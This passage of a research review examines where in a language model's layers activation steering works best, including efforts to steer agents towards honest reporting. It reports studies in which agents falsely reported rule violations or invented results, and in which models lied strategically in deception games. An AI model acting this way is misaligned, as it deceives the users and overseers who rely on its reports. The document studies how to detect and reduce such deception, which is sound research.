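Most of the benefit appeared only at a strength of 8, and stronger steering at all five layers destroyed the reports. Even at 8, steered reports were generally much longer, and in the deployment example the steered model disclosed what it had done but garbled the details of who owned the key.

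In a repeat on 196 new episodes, steering reduced false reports from 77% to 52% but raised candid disclosures only from 11% to 24%. About half of the drop in false reports came from reports that were neither false nor fully open. Steering only the reasoning worked about as well as steering everything, but steering only the final report made it repetitive. The same direction did not reduce the other kinds of lies that agents told when they continued working after a violation. The measured rate of those lies rose from 48% to 60%.

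Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, steered every layer of Qwen3-14B, but only when a detector predicted deception. Their agent faced obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file, and could either admit the problem or invent a result. Half of the 500 test runs were deceptive without steering. At a coefficient of 2.0, the share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. The detector had flagged 264 runs, which ended as follows:

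| Without steering | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 deceptive runs | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| 48 honest runs | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering towards honesty thus made 13 honest runs deceptive. The damage would probably have been greater without the detector, which left the other 202 honest runs unsteered. A coefficient of 2.5 reduced deception further, but it also made more runs invalid, which lowered the share of honest runs. Measuring only deception would therefore have led researchers to choose the stronger setting, even though it was worse overall.

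Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction, so some of the 121 corrections may have come from disturbing the model, as in Luikham's experiment. Because they steered every layer together, their results also can't show which layers produced the benefit and which produced the invalid runs.

### Directions that detect lies but don't reduce them

Fayyazi and colleagues first tried steering against the direction that best predicted a false report. The direction predicted lies well on held-out episodes, but steering against it did not help. The share of false reports went from 79% to 81%, and in a later test with the strongest dose it rose from 73% to 84%. The predictive direction was nearly orthogonal to the honesty direction that did work (cosine similarity −0.009).

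The way they built the detector helps to explain this. Its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_lie − μ_honest)

where the two μ terms are the average activations before lying and honest reports, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives most weight to the most consistent differences, even when they are tiny. Suppose that lying raises one number in the activations by 10, with a variance of 100, and another by 1, with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the detector weights them by 0.1 and 100. It points almost entirely along the second number, which may have no influence on what the model writes. Two detectors trained on different episodes were even at right angles to each other.

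An ordinary difference-in-means vector did no better. When Fayyazi and colleagues subtracted averages taken across different episodes, at most 37% of reports survived. The model's reasoning dwelt on its violation, but the model often never started a message to the user. Fayyazi and colleagues argue that such a vector mixes the difference between honesty and lying with differences in the episodes' topics.

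Luikham found a similar mismatch between tokens. A classifier for spontaneous deception scored 53% at the end of the prompt, where chance is 50%, and 93% during the answer. Yet directions from the end of the prompt worked better for steering. One possible reason is that activations during the answer reflect the words of a lie in progress, while those at the end of the prompt come before the model has committed to lying. The classifiers also did best at layer 35, just beyond the layers that Luikham steered.

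Feature labels can also mislead. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it held a secret role and could win by lying about it. They adjusted more than 100 sparse autoencoder features that a language model had labelled as related to deception. The model kept lying even when these features were set to their minimum. Suppressing features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself worked. Adjusting features related to identity often sent the model into incoherent loops.

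DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the labels on deception features may be wrong or that strategic lying may be spread over many features. The labelled deception features they examined in a smaller model were rarely active while it lied, which supports the first explanation. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal may play no part when the model itself deceives someone. The experiments were preliminary and didn't compare layers, so they are evidence against relying on labels but not against steering at a particular depth.

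### Evidence from frontier models

Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models in their game, without telling any of them to deceive. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in all 49 of their games as the informed agent, while GPT-5.6 Terra was deceptive in 6% of its games in that role. Within each company's family, the more capable models were not more honest. Deception largely disappeared in six of the eight models when all the players learned that one of them knew which room was deadly.

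These results show how often the models deceive, but not which layers to steer. Casey and colleagues tested the models through an online service that gives no access to activations, so for steering they used the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. They applied the set-target method of Herbster and colleagues at layer 32, and deception fell to 0%. This is more convincing than a count of false statements would be, because the game's rules kept the model from reaching 0% by staying silent. Part of the drop could still have come from mixed behaviour, which counts as neither honest nor deceptive.

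Training the same model to be honest reduced deception to 6%. With 49 games per condition, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the game doesn't show that steering works better than training. Casey and colleagues took layer 32 from the earlier work and tested no others, so the game also doesn't show whether that layer was a good choice. Only the companies that run closed frontier models, or evaluators they give access to the activations, could run a layer sweep on those models.

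## Choosing layers by prediction, per input or in groups

Borrowing a layer from earlier work, as Casey and colleagues did, takes little work but assumes that a good layer in one model is also good in another. A layer sweep avoids that assumption but takes much more work. To reduce that work, several researchers have looked for a score that they can compute from a model's activations before steering it. If depth had one fixed effect, a simple score should always find the right layer. Others vary the layer with the input, or spread the steering over many layers, instead of looking for a single best layer.

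### Reading the answer with the output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, a tool that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream at some layer and passes it straight through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W, as if the layers in between did not exist. Billa's main score, part of a set of measures called the Linear Accessibility Profile, is the share of prompts for which this shortcut already gives the right answer:

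A = share of prompts where the top token of W·Norm(h) is correct

The idea comes from the late limit, where steering changes the logits by roughly αWv. A vector for "Paris" should then work only at layers where the model already represents the answer in a form that W can decode.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of question tested, and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network, raised the probability of the target answer by at most 0.6 percentage points. When Billa steered from London towards Paris at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same edit at layer 13 left the text unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, steering also had an effect late in the network, at layer 13, but not at the middle layer, 8.

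The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the target answer's probability in Gemma-2-2B for each way of choosing the layer. The last column uses the layer where a trained linear classifier best recognised the target answer.

| Questions | Best of all layers | Highest A | Second-to-last layer | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word forms and opposites | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | not tested |
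| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The score did very well, but so did always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement. The geography result also depends on ruling out the final layer in advance. Without that rule, the score selected the final layer, where steering achieved 0.1% of the best possible effect.

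Billa's score is more useful for predicting whether a concept can be steered at all. In five models, the highest score at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across about two dozen pairs of answers such as Europe and Asia. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that can't be read with W at any layer and can't be steered. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

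Billa also measured side effects as the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic, the reported ratios imply a divergence of about 0.06 at layer 13 and 0.29 at layer 23. The edit at layer 23 had larger side effects, but it also affected the answer about 40 times as much as the edit at layer 13.

These results are for the probability of a single next token, the measure that most favours late edits. For refusal in a 1B Llama model, Billa instead used a score of how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. That separation was already 98.8% at the middle layer, and steering worked from that layer onward. So the middle layer's failure may be specific to short factual answers.

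### The gap between reading and steering

The classifier in Billa's comparison was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet the layer where it was most accurate was sometimes nearly useless for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using three models that take text, sound and images. They trained linear classifiers to recognise emotions such as joy and anger at each layer. They then steered at each layer by adding a vector 12% as long as the residual stream vector, and used a separate classifier to judge the emotion in the model's written output.

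| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues say that steering in the right place has about 26 times the effect. That figure compares steering at four layers, which raised the probability of joy by 0.549, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.021. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, so the fair ratio, comparing one layer with one layer, is about 7. Even that ratio is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for both single-layer effects include zero.

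To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs both readable information and enough remaining computation to act on it:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

θ is the lowest useful classifier accuracy and τ is the lowest useful number of remaining layers. Suppose that θ is 0.50 and τ is 0. A layer with 56% accuracy and 13 layers to go scores 0.06 × 13 = 0.78. One with 66% accuracy and 7 layers to go scores 1.12. The last layer scores zero however accurate the classifier is.

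With θ and τ fitted to each model, the formula correctly put the best steering layer at 20 in the Qwen model and put it at 16 in Phi-4, one layer too late. In MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, nine layers too early. The Qwen and Phi-4 results are weak evidence for the formula, since two adjustable numbers had to match only one observed layer in each model. The formula could not have been right for MiniCPM, where the best steering layer comes after the layer where reading is best. Beyond that reading layer, accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain, so the product can't be higher there.

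MiniCPM may also be a poor test case. Steering it towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect (0.022, confidence interval −0.064 to 0.122), so which layer appears best for steering could be partly due to noise.

Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the Qwen model. Words for the target emotion entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the one where steering worked best. They recommend steering before the model has selected a word, whereas Billa recommends steering once the answer can be decoded with W. The recommendations probably differ because Billa scored a single token, while Wang and colleagues judged the tone of up to 80 tokens of text. The same difference in measurement separated Wu and colleagues from Jeong and colleagues.

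### A score based on how much the examples differ

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) score each layer by how widely the differences between paired examples are spread, before averaging them to compute the difference in means. They rescale the activations so that every entry varies equally, treat each difference as a point, and join all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines. They then choose the layer with the longest network.

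In one dimension, the shortest network connecting the points 1, 2 and 4 has length 3. Adding 100 to each point leaves the length at 3 but raises the average difference from about 2.3 to about 102.3. The score therefore barely depends on the steering vector itself, apart from an indirect effect through the rescaling.

It's odd that this works, since you would expect an average to represent the examples less well when they disagree more. Nguyen and colleagues prove that greater spread raises their score but lowers a standard measure of how well the two kinds of activation separate. The two criteria can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof doesn't show that the more spread-out layer is better for steering.

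The evidence for the score is therefore experimental. Nguyen and colleagues steered five models towards six personality traits and beliefs, at one, two or three layers, and measured the probability of the yes-or-no answer that fitted the trait. They compared their score with LayerNavigator, an earlier method by Sun and colleagues that favours layers where the two kinds of activation separate well and the differences point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues report that their score did better in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one.

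Their results table shows that this count comes from a variant that first rescales every difference to length 1. The main version won seven comparisons, lost seven and tied one. The variant's success is a problem for the theory, because the variant discards the lengths of the differences, and Nguyen and colleagues say earlier scores are wrong to ignore those lengths.

The largest gains came in Qwen2.5-3B, where the variant reached 79.7% with three layers, compared with 66.2% for LayerNavigator, 64.3% without steering and 61.1% for the main version. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 of 36, while the variant chose 33 to 35. Layers that close to the output may suit yes-or-no answers better than longer text. The choice of layer hardly mattered in the 7B and 32B Qwen models, where all the methods, including picking layers at random, came within about two points of one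 another.

### Curvature and the best layer for refusal

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study how the later layers respond to small changes in the steering vector. They define a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of a first token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "I" for a refusal beginning "I can't". They estimate the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. A small change along a "sharp" direction, where the second derivative is large, can alter the output greatly and differently for each prompt, while a change along a "flat" direction has a weak but more consistent effect.

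They kept only the part of each steering vector that lay along the flattest directions, and looked for the layer where that part moved the fewest prompts the wrong way.

| Behaviour | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Honest disagreement | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Respectful replies | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Positive sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |

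No single depth works for every model or every behaviour. The exact layer numbers for refusal are uncertain because Azizi and colleagues tried only three layers per model: 10, 16 and 20 in Qwen and Llama, and 8, 10 and 12 in Mistral. The best layer in each model was at the edge of the range tested, so a better one could lie outside it. The percentages listed beside the layers as wrong-way rates also seem to be mislabelled, because 10 of the 12 equal the layer's depth as a share of the network, including all three for refusal.

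Removing the sharp part of the ordinary vector had a large effect at the layers tested, though that part made up only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering Qwen towards refusal with the ordinary vector lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to between 36 and 44%. With the sharp part removed, steering raised the rate to between 88 and 98%. A layer may therefore look bad for steering only because its vector is bad. Layer 20 did best on the first token, but layer 10 gave the best results in written text.

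Azizi and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 for those written answers, but checked Qwen for refusals of harmless requests only at 1 and 2. At a coefficient of 1, such refusals rose from 4% to 16% with the ordinary vector and 11% with the cleaned one. The rate of such refusals at the strength that produced 98% refusal is unknown.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, located a layer by comparing the directions of steering vectors for personas, such as an evil or a humorous one, at different depths. The direction turned sharply at the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, then stayed nearly constant. In each model, steering a block's output gave strong control only at this attention block, and not at any other attention or feed-forward block. Steering only three of the block's attention heads, the parallel units that make it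 up, damaged coherence less than steering the whole residual stream at a similar strength of persona.

Layer 20 also worked best in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model Wang and colleagues used for their main analysis. Its language model derives from Qwen2.5. Raj also found that the best layers were later in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Results from the same model are therefore a better first guess than a general rule about depth, though the layer-10 result for respectful replies in Qwen shows that this guess can be wrong.

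### Choosing layers for each input

All these scores are used to choose one set of layers for every prompt. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested whether the best layers differ between prompts. They used two 32-layer models and the same kind of yes-or-no questions about traits as Nguyen and colleagues. For each question, they tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers. That search requires knowing the wanted answer, so they also trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone.

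The table gives the average probability of the wanted answer over six traits, calculated from their results for each trait. They chose the fixed layers knowing the test answers, which gives those layers an advantage.

| Layers steered | Llama 3 8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 86.8% |
| Best single layer, same for all questions | 85.3% | 88.7% |
| One layer predicted per question | 87.0% | 88.6% |
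| Three layers with the best individual effects, same for all | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Three layers predicted per question | 94.2% | 90.0% |

Choosing one layer per question added little or nothing over the best fixed layer. Choosing three per question added almost 9 points in Llama but only 1.3 in Aya, where the unsteered model was already nearly certain of most answers. On the questions that steering could still improve, the trained network achieved 93% of the gain from exhaustive search in Llama and 66% in Aya.

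Most of this benefit didn't require separate layers for each question. Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a classifier to predict whether "yes" or "no" was the wanted answer, then used one fixed set of three layers for "yes" and another for "no". With three layers, the network that ranked layers for each question beat this simpler system in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. In Llama, a fixed set of layers tended to help when the wanted answer was "yes" and do harm when it was "no", so much of the gain came from predicting which answer was wanted.

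A system that is given the target answer could also raise that answer's logit directly. This makes the result hard to extend to honesty or refusal in free text, where there is no single target token. Nelwan and Wicaksono did have another model rate how far the written explanations endorsed the trait. In Llama, this rating rose from 0.475 to 0.640, but choosing layers per question did no better on it than a fixed choice.

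Nguyen and colleagues ran the per-question method on their own five models. It averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for their main score, and took about twice as long. However, the figures in their main results table give an average of 81.5% for their unit-length variant, which used the same layers for every question about a trait.

### Many small pushes instead of one

Spreading a push over several layers could reduce the damage it does if damage grows with the square of a small coefficient, as in the simplified transformer of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Suppose this holds at every layer, the wanted effects of several pushes add up, and their side effects are unrelated. If one push of strength 1 does one unit of damage, four pushes of strength ¼ have the same wanted effect but do 4 × (¼)², or a quarter of a unit, of damage.

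If the four pushes have identical side effects, these add up before squaring, and the damage is (4 × ¼)² = 1, so nothing is saved. In general, if the side effects of K equal pushes have cosine similarity c to one another, the damage relative to a single push is

[1 + (K − 1)c] / K

Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the steering vectors in Llama's most effective layers had an average pairwise similarity of 0.65. If their side effects overlapped to the same degree, dividing the steering among four layers would reduce the damage by about a quarter.

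The benefit depends on making each push smaller, which many experiments don't do. Four full-strength vectors of length 1, with a similarity of 0.65, add up to a length of 3.4. Wang and colleagues added a 12% push at each of four layers, so the total could have been nearly four times as large as for one layer. That larger total may be the only reason they found a larger effect. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose 49%, from 5.62 to 8.39, an increase they call moderate.

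Nelwan and Wicaksono observed the collapse directly. They counted a failure as severe when steering raised the perplexity of a written explanation by more than 100. Almost all of these failures, 915 of 942, came from steering Llama at full strength towards a desire to create allies. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Adding layers could also overturn correct answers without breaking the text. Across 2,400 tests, steering a fixed set of layers reversed 12 correct answers with one layer and 249 with five. The five-layer set corrected only 228 wrong answers.

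Dividing each push by the square root of the number of layers removed most of the collapse. With four fixed layers in Llama, the average rise in perplexity fell from 142.6 to 3.2, and the average effect on the wanted answer changed from a 4.0-point loss to a 10.1-point gain. The undivided pushes were therefore so strong that they reduced control as well as raising perplexity.

Another remedy is to stop adding layers once the predicted answer stops improving. This rule used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. The gain was 8.8 points, compared with 8.6 when always using three layers, and the rise in perplexity shrank from 3.2 to 2.0. Nearly all the improvement in perplexity came from the one case that had been collapsing.

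Because an edit at one layer changes what the next edit acts on, Nguyen and colleagues also tried recomputing the vectors and the choice of layers after each addition. Zou and colleagues had already recomputed the vectors this way. Recomputing both lowered Nguyen and colleagues' main score in eight of ten comparisons, though usually by less than a point.

### Strength scaled by layer and context

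Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, steer throughout the network but vary the strength at every layer and token. At each layer, a classifier estimates the probability g that the current activation belongs to unwanted text, such as toxic language. The edit is then

t′ = (1 − g)t + g·T(t)

Here t is the activation and T(t) is its value after ordinary steering. If g is 0.9, the activation moves 90% of the way to T(t), and if g is 0.05, it barely moves. A classifier's ability to detect a concept is therefore useful for deciding when to steer, although it is a poor guide to which layer to steer.

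The rule also limits how edits add up across layers. Once an early edit has moved an activation away from the toxic region, the classifiers at later layers give lower values of g, so their edits are weaker. Li and colleagues' all-layer honesty steering also had a detector, but that detector only switched the whole edit on or off.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained each classifier on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For every method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. These are the results with difference-in-means vectors:

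| Model | Toxic output: unsteered | Uniform strength | Scaled strength | MMLU: unsteered | Uniform strength | Scaled strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

Compared with uniform steering at the same places, scaling the strength gave more control in all three models, with almost the same drop in MMLU score. This comparison doesn't show whether scaled steering at many layers works better than steering at the best single layer.

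MMLU may also miss damage to the text that a steered model writes. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B towards six personas with increasing strength, its MMLU score changed by no more than 0.5% for five of them, even at strengths where its written answers were incoherent. Scaled steering is especially hard to judge with MMLU because it is designed to leave ordinary text alone, so any damage should be concentrated in the text it does steer.

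Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate this by steering a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. On a prompt about an old man in a forest, uniform steering made the model write about computer code, while scaled steering let it continue the story. But on a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, scaled steering at double strength made the model avoid the fruit by writing that the monkey lived in a text file.
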